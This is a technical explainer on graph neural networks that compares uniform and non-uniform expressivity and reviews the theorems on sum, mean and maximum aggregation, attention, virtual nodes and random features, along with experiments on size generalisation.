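# Uniform Expressivity and Size Generalisation: What Networks Can Compute on Inputs of Every Size and What Training Finds

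## Background: graph neural networks, uniform expressivity and size generalisation

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and returns either a value for each node or a single value for the whole graph. Its uses include drug design, weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation. A GNN accepts graphs of any size, so many people want to train one on small graphs and then apply it to much larger ones. One practical reason is that, for many optimisation problems, labelling a large training graph requires solving a large, hard problem (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021, *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*).

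Size generalisation means that a model trained on small graphs stays accurate on graphs larger than any in training. Uniform expressivity is a property of the architecture alone. An architecture has it for a given task if one fixed setting of its weights gives the right answer on graphs of every size. Uniform expressivity does not guarantee size generalisation, because training on small graphs may not find such a setting.

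### Graphs and the layers that process them

A graph has a set $V$ of nodes and a set $E$ of edges, each of which joins two nodes. The neighbours of a node $v$, written $N(v)$, are the nodes that share an edge with it. Each node has a short list of numbers called its features. In a molecule, these might encode the type of atom. If a task has no node features, theorists usually give every node the number 1, so that nodes differ only in how they are connected.

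The network stores a vector $h_v$ for every node, which starts as the node's features, and each layer replaces all of these vectors at once. Rosenbluth (2025), in *On The Uniform Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from RWTH Aachen, splits a layer into three steps:

$$m_{vw} = \mathrm{msg}(h_v, h_w) \ \text{ for each } w \in N(v), \qquad a_v = \mathrm{agg}\{\{m_{vw} : w \in N(v)\}\}, \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{comb}(h_v, a_v).$$

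The message is often just the neighbour's current vector. The aggregation is a sum, mean or maximum, taken separately in each coordinate, because neighbours have no particular order and the result must not depend on one. The double braces mark a multiset, a collection in which the same vector may appear several times. The combination step is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector (the bias), replaces negative entries with zero, and repeats this a few times. The replacement $\max(0,x)$ is called ReLU. Training adjusts the entries of the matrices and biases, which are called the weights. As *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out, a GNN without learned functions is a distributed algorithm in which every node runs the same program and exchanges messages with its neighbours.

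Yehudai and colleagues work with a common concrete version, in which $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function and layer $t$ has two matrices and a bias:

$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(W_2^{(t)} h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} W_1^{(t)} h_u^{(t-1)} + b^{(t)}\Big).$$

After $m$ such layers, a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most $m$ edges away. For a task with one answer per graph, a readout aggregates the final vectors of all nodes and passes the result through one more MLP.

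Two additions let distant nodes influence each other in fewer layers. A virtual node amounts to a readout inside every layer. The network aggregates over all nodes, transforms the result with an MLP and adds it to each node's vector. Self-attention instead computes a separate weighted average for each node. For each pair of nodes $v$ and $u$, it computes a score from their two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores belonging to $v$ into positive coefficients that add up to one, and $v$ receives the average of all the nodes' transformed vectors, weighted by those coefficients. A graph transformer is a graph network built on self-attention. GPS ("general, powerful, scalable"), a recurring example in the literature on size, runs message passing and self-attention side by side in each layer and adds the results. Graph transformers usually also receive positional encodings, which are precomputed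 node features that describe where a node sits in the graph.

None of these operations has a weight whose shape depends on the number of nodes. The dimensions of $W_1$ depend only on the lengths of the vectors, and a sum or a mean takes any number of terms, so the same GNN can run on graphs of any size. An ordinary MLP that reads a graph as a table of $n \times n$ possible edges cannot, because a larger graph would not fit its input. But a GNN that runs on a large graph does not necessarily give the correct output. If no training graph had a node with more than twenty neighbours, a node with five hundred can feed the combination step sums far outside the range seen in training, and the MLP will still return an output for them.

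### Two definitions of expressivity

Let $T$ be the target, the function that gives the right answer $T(G)$ for each graph $G$. Two definitions compete for the claim that an architecture "can compute" $T$, and they differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Non-uniform expressivity requires

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \forall n \;\; \exists F_n \;\; \forall G \text{ with } n \text{ nodes}: \;\; |F_n(G) - T(G)| \le \varepsilon,$$

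where each $F_n$ is a network of the given architecture with its weights filled in. Uniform expressivity requires

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists F \;\; \forall n \;\; \forall G \text{ with } n \text{ nodes}: \;\; |F(G) - T(G)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The first definition allows a different network for each size, while the second requires a single network that works for all sizes. Both let the network depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$, so even a uniformly expressive architecture may need new weights, or more of them, to reach a smaller error. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, make the same distinction for networks whose nodes start with random features, and call uniform expressivity a prerequisite for size generalisation.

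Rosenbluth informally describes a uniform model as an algorithm, since it takes inputs of any size, and a non-uniform model as closer to a lookup table. There are only finitely many graphs with a given number of nodes, so a non-uniform network need only store an answer for each. In *Distinguished in Uniform*, Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues (2024) examined proofs that graph transformers can approximate every function on graphs and found that the constructions essentially work this way, storing an answer for each of finitely many inputs. A two-layer MLP with the same positional encodings can do this too.

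Most of the theory nevertheless concerns the weaker, non-uniform notion, as the position paper *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (2024) notes. Rosenbluth objects that the networks in such proofs are either too large to build, or small enough but certain to fail on graphs larger than those in training. This criticism may be too harsh in some cases. *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?* (2024) considers a family of logical queries that GNNs with the smooth activation function tanh cannot express uniformly, and constructs networks for them whose size grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the largest number of neighbours. One such network could therefore serve for any graph likely to occur in practice. The difficulty remains for a network trained on small graphs, though, because the non-uniform definition doesn't require any connection between the network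 for size 20 and the one for size 2,000.

### An example: counting nodes

Suppose the task is to report the number of nodes, $n$, and every node starts with the feature 1. A network with a sum readout can do this exactly for every $n$ with the same weights. The layers leave the 1s unchanged, the readout adds them to get $n$, and the final MLP multiplies by 1 and adds 0.

If every node starts with the feature 1, a mean readout averages the 1s to 1, whatever $n$ is. Earlier layers could recover the count on some graphs, but not on graphs without edges. In those graphs every node starts with the same vector and receives no messages, so after any number of layers all nodes share a vector $c$ that does not depend on $n$. The mean of $n$ copies of $c$ is $c$. The network therefore gives the same output for 3 isolated nodes as for 3,000, and no single number is close to both counts. The same argument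 rules out a maximum readout. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) makes the underlying observation that mean and maximum return the same value for identical features regardless of how many there are.

Under the non-uniform definition, the mean-readout architecture passes. For graphs with 30 nodes, set the last bias to 30 and all other weights to zero, and the output is correct on every graph of that size. For 31 nodes, use 31. This is a lookup table with one entry, and it shows how little the non-uniform definition can ask for. (Some authors require the network for $n$ to work on all graphs of up to $n$ nodes. The trick then fails.)

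### What learning requires

Rosenbluth's thesis names two conditions for successful learning. First, the set of functions that an architecture can compute as its weights vary must contain the target function, or a sequence of functions that converges to it. Second, if it does, the learning algorithm must be able to find the target. Expressivity results concern only the first condition. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, where they remark that expressivity results do not explain how to choose, from all the available functions, the one that approximates a given algorithm. The problem of size generalisation arises when the first condition holds but the second does not.

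The usual way of choosing is to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the training examples. For graphs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ it may be the average error,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} |f(x_i) - y_i|.$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights and takes thousands of small steps. At each step, it takes a small batch of examples, finds the direction in which changing the weights would lower the loss on that batch most steeply, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. Adam, the variant used in most GNN experiments, also adapts the step length for each weight. A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. There may be many global minima, and they need to agree only on the training examples.

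Node counting shows how far the outputs of networks that agree on the training sizes can differ at other sizes. If the sum readout has a final step with two weights, its output on a graph with $n$ nodes is $wn + b$. When it is trained only on graphs with 20 nodes, the loss is zero everywhere on the line $20w + b = 20$, but only $w = 1$, $b = 0$ is right at other sizes. Plain gradient descent moves $(w, b)$ only along the direction $(20, 1)$, so the point where it meets the line depends on where it started, and a random start leads to $(1, 0)$ with probability zero. Yehudai and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer GNN that counts edges.

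One could try to choose among the minima by regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that penalises some weight settings more than others. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. In the example, a very light L2 penalty selects $w \approx 0.998$ and $b \approx 0.05$, and the network then outputs about 997.6 for a graph of 1,000 nodes. The L1 penalty selects the correct pair, but only by luck. For edge counting, Yehudai and colleagues show that in general neither penalty selects the solution that generalises.

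More varied training data helps the two-weight network completely. Graphs of 10 nodes and of 50 nodes leave $w = 1$, $b = 0$ as the only global minimum. It does not help a slightly richer network in the same way, because one additional ReLU unit is enough to compute

$$n - \max(0,\, n - 50),$$

which is exact on every graph of up to 50 nodes and equals 50 on every larger one. The architecture is uniformly expressive for the task, the training loss is zero, and the network is useless beyond the training range. No measurement on graphs of up to 50 nodes can distinguish it from the network that counts correctly.

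### How experimenters test for it

The standard experiment trains a network on graphs up to some size and tests it on larger ones. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), which covers 30 classical textbook algorithms, the training inputs have 16 nodes and the test inputs have 64. Each algorithm has 1,000 training examples. Training runs for 10,000 steps of Adam on batches of 32. The experimenters use early stopping, keeping the version of the network that scores best on 32 separate validation examples.

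The validation graphs also have 16 nodes, so picking the version that does best on them does not specifically favour one that works on larger graphs. *Triplet Edge Attention for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) therefore validates on 32-node graphs, to guard against overfitting to one size, and still tests on 64. This is sensible, but it requires correct answers for some larger graphs, and a good test score no longer shows what training and selection on small graphs alone would have achieved.

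Studies differ widely in the graph sizes they use for training and testing. For one task, Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues trained on random graphs of 10 to 50 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 200. *GraphUniverse* (2025), a generator of synthetic graphs, trains on 50 to 200 nodes and tests on 250 to 400 and on 550 to 700. The algorithmic tasks in *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) change the distribution of the test graphs as well as their size, so a failure there may not be due to size alone. Any such test stops at some finite size, so it can refute the claim that a trained network works on all graphs but cannot establish it.

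Results also depend on the measure of error. The formal definitions of expressivity use additive error, $|f(G) - T(G)|$. Relative error divides this by the magnitude of the correct answer, $|f(G) - T(G)| / |T(G)|$. Suppose training leaves the counting network with $w = 1.01$ and $b = -0.3$. Its additive error never exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 50 nodes, but then grows without bound, reaching 9.7 at 1,000 nodes and 99.7 at 10,000. By the uniform definition, the network therefore does not approximate the count to any accuracy. Most users would still call it a success, because its relative error is below 1 per cent at both of those larger sizes.

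Rosenbluth reports relative error in experiments where the correct answer ranges from 1 to 1,000, arguing that this is what a practitioner would care about. Rosenbluth treats a relative error of 1 or more as strong evidence of failure, since a network that always outputs 0 has a relative error of 1. For one task, counting triangles, *GraphUniverse* uses a third measure, the average error divided by the average number of nodes. This measure need not track relative error, because the number of triangles in a graph does not have to grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

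### Four positions

Researchers have given four main answers to what decides whether a network trained on small graphs works on large ones. Rosenbluth holds that trained networks generalise in size significantly better when their architecture can express the target uniformly. Yehudai and colleagues argue that when large graphs contain local structures that the small ones lack, training tends to settle on solutions that fit the small graphs and fail on the large ones, even where a solution for all sizes exists. A third view, called algorithmic alignment, influenced the design of the CLRS benchmark. It holds that generalisation depends on how closely the steps of the architecture match those of the target computation, because a close match leaves only simple pieces to learn. Wittig and colleagues hold that the right finite set of training graphs, with a suitable regularisation term, can guarantee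 accuracy at every size for a broad class of algorithms, provided that training brings the loss low enough.

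## What one graph network can and cannot compute at every graph size

All four positions start from the same theorems about what a single network with fixed weights can compute, whether or not training finds it.

### Yes/no questions about nodes

The best-known positive result concerns questions such as "is this node red, with at least one blue neighbour?" Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, proved that GNNs with sum aggregation can answer every question of this sort that the logic GC2 can express. One setting of the weights gives the exact answer at every node of every graph. GC2 is the guarded two-variable fragment of first-order logic with counting, and *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* equates it with what logicians call graded modal logic. Its simplest formulas state the colour of a node $x$, and three rules build larger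 formulas from formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$:

$$\neg\varphi(x), \qquad \varphi(x) \wedge \psi(x), \qquad \exists^{\ge N} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \varphi(y)\big).$$

The last means that at least $N$ neighbours of $x$ satisfy $\varphi$. The word "guarded" refers to the condition $E(x,y)$, which lets a formula move from $x$ only to a neighbour of $x$. In this notation the question above is

$$\delta(x) = \text{Red}(x) \wedge \exists y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \text{Blue}(y)\big).$$

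The proof builds a network with one coordinate for each part of the formula. A coordinate is 1 at nodes where its part is true and 0 elsewhere. Let $\text{clip}(z) = \max(0, \min(z, 1))$, which a small ReLU network can compute. The input includes the coordinates for Red and Blue. The first layer sums the neighbours' Blue coordinates and clips the sum, giving 1 if the node has a blue neighbour and 0 otherwise. The second layer computes $\text{clip}(\text{Red} + \text{result} - 1)$, which is 1 only when both Red and the result are 1. Negation is $\text{clip}(1 - z)$. For "at least $N$ neighbours", the network subtracts $N - 1$ from the sum of the neighbours' coordinates before clipping. A node with three blue neighbours gets the same value as a node with three million, because clipping removes the excess before the next layer. The number of layers depends on the formula, not on the graph.

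Barceló and colleagues also proved a converse, that GNNs without a global readout in their layers can compute a first-order property only if it is in GC2, whatever aggregation they use. For example, whether the graph contains an isolated node is a first-order property outside GC2. A GNN with a fixed number of layers cannot compute it, because no message from the isolated node reaches the rest of the graph. The converse does not cover properties that first-order logic cannot express, and GNNs can compute some of these. One is whether a node has more red neighbours than blue ones, which a sum GNN computes by subtracting one sum from the other and clipping the result.

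A virtual node removes the restriction to neighbours. Barceló and colleagues showed that GNNs with a virtual node can express every query in C2, the same two-variable counting logic without the guard. They left open whether such networks can express more than C2. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) proves that they can. *The logic of rational graph neural networks* (2023) proves that networks cannot express some GC2 queries when their activation functions are ratios of polynomials instead of ReLU.

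Sum seems to be the only aggregation needed for this kind of question. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) shows that maximum GNNs answer exactly the node queries of ordinary modal logic, which is GC2 without counting beyond "at least one", so sum GNNs can answer all of them too. Sum is no longer enough when the network has to return a number.

### Sum, mean and maximum

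Colour refinement is a classical procedure for telling nodes apart. All nodes start with the same colour, and in each round a node's new colour encodes its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. No message-passing GNN can separate two nodes that colour refinement gives the same colour. For graphs up to any fixed size, some sum GNN separates all the nodes that colour refinement separates. Mean and maximum lose information about how often a value occurs. Many researchers therefore concluded that sum GNNs can do everything that mean and maximum GNNs can.

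Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023), in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, found two gaps in this reasoning. The older result allows a different network for each graph size, and it concerns telling inputs apart rather than computing a particular value for each. In the uniform setting, they proved that none of the three aggregations can compute everything the other two can. The table lists the test graphs, each with a centre node where the network must output the target.

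| Graph | Target at the centre | Can compute it | Cannot approximate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ leaves, every feature 1 | $k$ | sum | mean, maximum |
| $k$ leaves with 0, one leaf with $b \in \{0,1\}$ | $b/(k+1)$ | mean | maximum |
| the same | $b$ | maximum | mean |
| $k$ leaves with feature $c$, centre 0 | $c$ | mean, maximum | sum |
| $k$ middle nodes, each joined to the centre and to the same $c$ outer nodes, every feature 1 | $c$ | sum combined with mean or maximum | sum |

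The first row covers the star graph. Let $m$ be the number of layers, $d$ the largest number of inputs to any layer, and $a$ the largest Lipschitz constant of any MLP in the network, meaning the most that one output can change per unit of change in one input. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe state that the centre's value in a mean or maximum GNN is at most $(da)^m$ for every $k$. Because this bound does not depend on $k$, such a network cannot follow a target that grows without limit as $k$ increases.

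The proof in Rosenbluth's thesis arrives at the constant $(2da)^m$ but ignores biases. A network with all weights zero and a bias of 5 has $a = 0$, which makes the constant 0, yet it outputs 5. The conclusion still holds by the same argument as for counting isolated nodes. The leaves always share one vector, so neither their mean or maximum nor the centre's output depends on $k$.

Mean and maximum GNNs fail on each other's targets in similar ways. If one leaf carries a 1 and the other $k$ leaves carry 0, the maximum is 1 for every $k$. A maximum GNN therefore gives the same output for every $k$, but the target mean is $1/2$ for $k=1$ and $1/101$ for $k=100$. In the third row, a mean GNN receives either 0 or $1/(k+1)$. These two inputs get closer as $k$ grows, and so do the outputs, because an MLP has a finite Lipschitz constant. The correct answers stay at 0 and 1, so for large $k$ the error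 is close to one half on at least one of them.

Sum GNNs can approximate both of these targets whenever the input features lie between 0 and 1. To approximate a maximum to within 0.1, the network encodes each neighbour's value as a column of ten cells, which fill in order and hold at most 0.1 each. The value 0.8, for example, fills the first eight cells. Summing the columns over all neighbours can push a cell above 0.1, so the next layer caps each cell at 0.1. The total of the cells is then the maximum to within 0.1. A similar construction approximates the mean. Greater accuracy requires more cells and therefore a larger network, but the network's size does not depend on the graph.

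This fails when features are unbounded. In the fourth row, the centre receives $kc$ from $k$ leaves with value $c$ in a sum GNN, and must output $c$. After one layer its value depends only on the product, so 2 leaves with value 50 and 100 leaves with value 1 produce the same output. Further layers can supply $k$ separately, since every leaf can also send a 1, but the network would then have to divide $kc$ by $k$, which a ReLU network cannot do over an unbounded range.

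The proof makes this precise. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so at any given input an MLP agrees with one of finitely many affine functions. Working through the layers, the centre's value for each pair $(k, c)$ equals one of finitely many polynomials. All information about $c$ reaches the centre through a sum over $k$ identical leaves, so $c$ appears in these polynomials only in terms that also contain $k$:

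$$p(k,c) = b_0 + \sum_{i \ge 1} k^i q_i(c).$$

Now fix $c$ and let $k$ grow. Each polynomial either diverges to plus or minus infinity or equals its constant $b_0$. A network whose output stays near $c$ must therefore end up at one of finitely many constants, and choosing $c$ far above the largest of them makes the error arbitrarily large. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe note that their impossibility results also hold for relative error, which is a more lenient measure.

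The last row shows that the problem does not need large input features. Every node starts with the value 1, so each middle node gets $c + 1$, its number of neighbours, by summing in the first layer. The centre then gets the same number by taking the mean over the middle nodes. In a network with sums alone, everything about $c$ again reaches the centre multiplied by $k$. The earlier construction for bounded features does not apply, because the values are no longer bounded after one summation. Sum combined with mean is thus strictly stronger than sum alone, even on graphs without features.

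Sum GNNs also cannot answer some yes/no questions when features are unbounded. In an example from Rosenbluth's thesis, $k$ nodes have the integer feature $d$, another $k$ nodes have the integer feature $c$, and every node in one group is a neighbour of every node in the other. The question is whether a node's own feature exceeds the average of its neighbours' features. A mean GNN can answer this by subtracting one from the other and clipping the result, but no sum GNN can answer it for all $k$, $c$ and $d$. This is consistent with the result about maximum GNNs and modal logic, which concerns nodes with a fixed set of colours.

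Combining several aggregations also has limits. Rosenbluth and colleagues show that on a star with $k$ leaves where every feature is 1, any fixed combination of sum, mean and maximum gives the centre a value that is piecewise polynomial in $k$. The number of pieces is limited, so a single polynomial applies from some $k$ onwards. Such a network therefore cannot approximate $\sqrt{k}$ or compute whether $k$ is even.

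A GNN's messages may depend on the sending neighbour alone or on both endpoints of the edge. Whether this choice affects expressivity also depends on whether one network must handle every graph size. Grohe and Rosenbluth (2024) found in *Are Targeted Messages More Effective?* that the two versions are equally expressive non-uniformly, when each size may have its own network. Uniformly, messages that depend on both endpoints make sum GNNs strictly more expressive, but they add nothing for mean or maximum aggregation.

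### Self-attention and virtual nodes

A similar pair of results holds for global communication. *Distinguished in Uniform* shows that universality in the non-uniform setting comes mostly from positional encodings. One common encoding uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with the node degrees on its diagonal and $-1$ for every edge. One can reconstruct the whole graph from the full set of eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Even a two-layer MLP with these encodings can therefore serve as a lookup table for all graphs of a fixed size, so non-uniform universality is not evidence in favour of self-attention.

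Neither GPS nor a GNN with a virtual node is universal in the uniform setting. Rosenbluth and colleagues derive this from the fact that a fixed network of either kind processes a graph in time polynomial in its size. Deciding whether a graph's nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour is NP-hard. A network that could approximate the function that is 1 on graphs that can be coloured this way and 0 on all others would solve this problem in polynomial time, so no such network exists if P ≠ NP. The argument also holds with any positional encoding computable in polynomial time.

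The same work separates the two architectures from each other using two target functions on graphs without edges. The first is $|V|^2$, the square of the number of nodes. In a GPS layer, the weighted averages of self-attention cannot exceed the largest value they average. The message-passing half adds nothing that grows with the number of nodes, because no node has neighbours. So if the input features and positional encodings lie in a fixed range, every node's vector also lies in a fixed range after each layer, however many nodes the graph has.

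The output for the whole graph can still grow, because a sum readout adds $n$ such vectors. It grows at most in proportion to $n$, which is why the target is $n^2$. GPS with a sum readout can count the nodes by adding up ones, but it cannot square the count. A network with a virtual node can, because the virtual node sums the ones and sends the total $n$ back to every node, and the final readout then adds $n$ copies of $n$. Measuring relative error does not help GPS here either, because an output that grows linearly becomes negligible compared with $n^2$.

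The second target goes the other way. The graph $G_{l,r}$ has no edges, $l$ nodes with the feature $(2,1)$ and $l \cdot r$ nodes with the feature $(2,2)$. The target is

$$h(G_{l,r}) = l\left(\frac{3 + 2re^{9}}{1 + re^{9}} + r\,\frac{3 + 2re^{12}}{1 + re^{12}}\right).$$

The formula is simply what one particular attention head computes. Self-attention scores a pair of nodes by multiplying a "query" number from one by a "key" number from the other. With weights $(1,1)$ for the query, $(2,3)$ for the key and $(2,-1)$ for the transformed value, nodes of the first type have query 3, key 7 and value 3, and nodes of the second type have query 4, key 10 and value 2. A first-type node thus gives score 21 to its own type and 30 to the other, and the softmax turns these into weights proportional to $e^{21}$ and $e^{30}$. Its average is

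$$\frac{3l e^{21} + 2lr e^{30}}{l e^{21} + lr e^{30}} = \frac{3 + 2re^9}{1 + re^9}.$$

The second fraction arises in the same way from the scores 28 and 40, and a sum readout over all nodes gives $h$ exactly.

A virtual node gives every node the same weight when it aggregates. Sums over the graph produce polynomials in $l$ and $r$, and means produce denominators that are powers of $1 + r$. The network's output is always one of finitely many functions built from these polynomials and denominators. None of these functions equals $h$, whose denominators are $1 + re^9$ and $1 + re^{12}$. Two different rational functions of $r$ can agree at only finitely many points, so the output differs from $h$ for every large enough $r$. Since $h$ is proportional to $l$, this difference grows without bound as $l$ increases.

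In practical terms this second separation is much weaker than the first. Rewriting the fractions gives

$$h(G_{l,r}) = 2|V| + l\left(\frac{1}{1 + re^9} + \frac{r}{1 + re^{12}}\right),$$

and the bracket is less than 0.00013. A network that outputs twice the number of nodes, which a virtual-node network can do exactly, misses $h$ by less than 0.007 when $l = 50$. Measured by relative error, which stays below 0.004 per cent for all $l$ and $r$, it succeeds at every size.

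Softmax is essential to this second result. Rosenbluth and colleagues point out that virtual-node GNNs can approximate transformers with linear attention, a variant that omits softmax and takes less compute. This follows from an earlier theorem, which also holds uniformly.

### Random features

Random node features are another popular way to make GNNs more expressive. If every node starts with random real numbers, then almost surely no two nodes share a feature, so each has its own identifier. For any fixed graph size, GNNs with such features can approximate every function on graphs, if we define the network's answer as its average output over the random draws. Nerem and colleagues proved that this universality does not hold when a single network must handle graphs of every size.

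The theorem covers networks whose output changes by at most $L\delta$ when no node's initial feature changes by more than $\delta$, with the same $L$ for graphs of every size. Mean, maximum and minimum aggregation with a mean readout satisfy this stability condition, as does a sum divided by the number of nodes in the graph. Plain sums satisfy it only when node degrees have a fixed limit, so the theorem does not cover plain sum GNNs on graphs with arbitrarily large degrees.

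The first step of the proof replaces the real-valued features with a finite set of colours. If every possible feature lies within $\delta$ of some colour, rounding each feature to its nearest colour changes the output by at most $L\delta$. The number of colours needed does not grow with the graph, so in a large enough graph many nodes share a colour, and the rounded features can no longer identify each node uniquely.

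The second step builds pairs of graphs on which these coincidences make message passing fail. Two separate triangles and one hexagon both have six nodes with two neighbours each, so message passing cannot distinguish them when all the nodes have the same colour. Nerem and colleagues join many such triangle–hexagon pairs with connecting pieces so that if message passing fails on any one pair, it also fails to distinguish the two large graphs. With $q$ equally likely colours, six nodes share one colour with probability $q^{-5}$, so both halves of a pair do so with probability $q^{-10}$. The probability that this happens in no pair shrinks exponentially as the number of pairs grows. Reliably distinguishing the two large graphs takes at least $\exp(\Omega(n/q^{10}))$ independent random draws.

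If a stable network's average outputs on the two graphs differed by some fixed amount, a fixed number of draws would be enough to detect the difference. So no stable network can approximate a target that is 1 on one graph of each pair and 0 on the other. A shortage of layers is not the obstacle, because the large graphs have diameter 2, meaning that no two nodes are more than two steps apart.

### How many graphs one network can tell apart

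The results so far rule out particular target functions. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Rosenbluth (2026) instead bounds the total number of different outputs that one GNN can give on $n$-node graphs whose nodes all start with the feature 1. This bound is polynomial in $n$, while the number of different $n$-node graphs grows roughly like $2^{n^2/2}$. The abstract calls this growth doubly exponential, which overstates it.

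The proof bounds the number of bits each node can hold when the weights are fixed rational numbers. The sum of $n$ numbers of $k$ bits each has about $k + \log n$ bits, and an MLP with fixed weights increases the bit length of its input by at most a constant factor. After a fixed number of layers, each node therefore holds only $O(\log n)$ bits, so it can take only $2^{O(\log n)}$ values, which is polynomial in $n$.

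Two rounds of colour refinement already separate far more. Rosenbluth considers graphs with a centre, $n$ middle nodes joined to it and $n$ outer nodes. After two rounds, the centre's colour encodes the degrees of all the middle nodes, which gives at least $\binom{2n-1}{n-1}$ different colours. This bound is 92,378 for a graph of 21 nodes and roughly quadruples with every two further nodes. The older theorem that GNNs match colour refinement still holds for each fixed size, but as graphs grow, any single sum GNN separates a vanishing fraction of what two rounds separate.

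The polynomial bound holds for sum GNNs but not for GNNs that combine sum and mean. Rosenbluth states it for any mixture of sum, mean and maximum, but the appendix treats a sum of fractions as if they all had the same denominator. That is correct for networks that use only sums, because fixed weights allow only a fixed set of denominators. It is wrong for networks that take means and then add them. For example, suppose the neighbours of a centre node have distinct prime degrees, and all their other neighbours are leaves. A first layer computes degrees, a second averages them over neighbours, and a third adds up the averages at the centre. For a given number of neighbours, the result determines the sum of $1/p$ over the primes $p$ involved, and different sets of primes have different sums. The number of such sets that fit into $n$ nodes grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, so the number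 of possible values at the centre does too.

Rosenbluth does not analyse softmax attention or activation functions such as the sigmoid, since both involve exponentials. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) suggests that sigmoid networks may be better than ReLU networks at giving different graphs different outputs, if a number theory conjecture about the exponential function is true. But the gaps between those outputs may be tiny, and ReLU networks can be stronger when the outputs must stay a fixed distance apart. The bound also does not apply to recurrent GNNs, which repeat their layers more often on larger graphs.

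The polynomial bound rules out targets with more than polynomially many values, such as a code that identifies each graph uniquely. The tasks in most experiments on size generalisation have few enough values to satisfy it. A yes/no question has two answers, and in a graph with $n$ nodes, the number of edges takes at most about $n^2/2$ values and the number of triangles at most about $n^3/6$.

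## The case that uniform expressivity predicts which trained networks generalise

The argument that uniform expressivity predicts which trained networks will work on larger graphs starts from the fact that training can only produce networks the architecture contains. If none of these approximates the target at every size, the trained network will be wrong on some graphs, whereas if one does, training could find it.

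In 2023, Rosenbluth and colleagues asked whether the existence of a network that works at every size would "increase the chance that a well-generalizing GNN will be learned". Two years later, Rosenbluth concluded in the thesis that trained networks handle larger graphs "significantly better" if their architecture can express the target uniformly. Rosenbluth wrote that networks whose architecture cannot do so "always show large errors on graphs even slightly larger" than the training graphs.

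On this view, an architecture that cannot express the target will fail on larger graphs, while one that can express it will succeed, or at least do better.

The theorems prove only a weak version of the first claim. If an architecture cannot express a target uniformly, there is some $\varepsilon$ such that every network of that architecture misses the target by more than $\varepsilon$ on some graph. But that graph may be far larger than any training graph, and the error may be tiny compared with the correct answer. Only experiments can show whether such architectures fail at sizes that matter in practice. No theorem supports the second claim, and in 2024 Rosenbluth and colleagues wrote only that a uniformly expressive model "can (sometimes) be learned".

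Each of their experiments uses a target that one architecture can express and another cannot, trains both architectures on small graphs, and tests them on larger ones.

### Copying a value from the neighbours

The first experiment, from 2023, used star graphs. A centre with feature 0 has $k$ leaves that all carry the same whole number $c$, and the network must output $c$ at the centre. Mean GNNs can do this for all $k$ and $c$, but sum GNNs cannot. Rosenbluth and colleagues trained two-layer networks of both kinds on the 10,000 graphs with $k$ and $c$ from 1 to 100, and tested them on graphs with $k$ and $c$ up to 1,000. They did not run maximum GNNs separately, because the maximum of identical values equals their mean.

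The mean GNN had a relative error below $10^{-4}$ for every combination of $k$ and $c$, and below $10^{-6}$ when $c$ was within its training range. The number of leaves made practically no difference to its error. The sum GNN had a relative error of about 1 at $k = 500$ even for $c$ up to 100, and its error grew further as either $k$ or $c$ increased.

The second experiment used graphs with a centre, $k$ middle nodes and $c$ outer nodes. Every feature is 1, and the target at the centre is again $c$. Rosenbluth and colleagues compared a sum GNN with a network that receives both the sum and the mean in every layer. The latter can compute the target exactly by using the sum in the first layer and the mean in the second.

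The sum GNN did about as badly as it had on the stars. The combined network did better, but its relative error was still around $10^{-1}$ at $k = 500$ and slightly larger at $k = 1000$, about a thousand times the mean GNN's error on the stars. Rosenbluth attributes the large error to a harder learning problem, since each layer has to use one aggregation and ignore the other.

A very small weight on an aggregation that the network should ignore is enough to cause an error of this size. For example, if the second layer keeps a weight of 0.0002 on the sum, which is $k(c+1)$ at the centre, the weight adds a relative error of about 2 per cent at $k = 100$, the edge of the training range, and 10 per cent at $k = 500$, unless $c$ is very small.

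Both experiments seem to confirm that inexpressive architectures fail. But the theorem does not explain why the sum GNN failed on stars with $c$ up to 100, because a sum GNN can give the exact answer on all of those graphs, whatever $k$ is. Each leaf sends the pair $(1, c)$, the centre receives $k$ and $kc$, and the final MLP computes

$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{100} \text{clip}(kc - kj + 1),$$

where clip again cuts values off at 0 and 1. The term for $j$ is 1 if $j \le c$ and 0 otherwise, so the terms add up to $c$. This takes two layers and 200 ReLU units. With 2,000 units, the same formula is exact over the whole test range. The target is inexpressible only because $c$ eventually exceeds any fixed number of terms.

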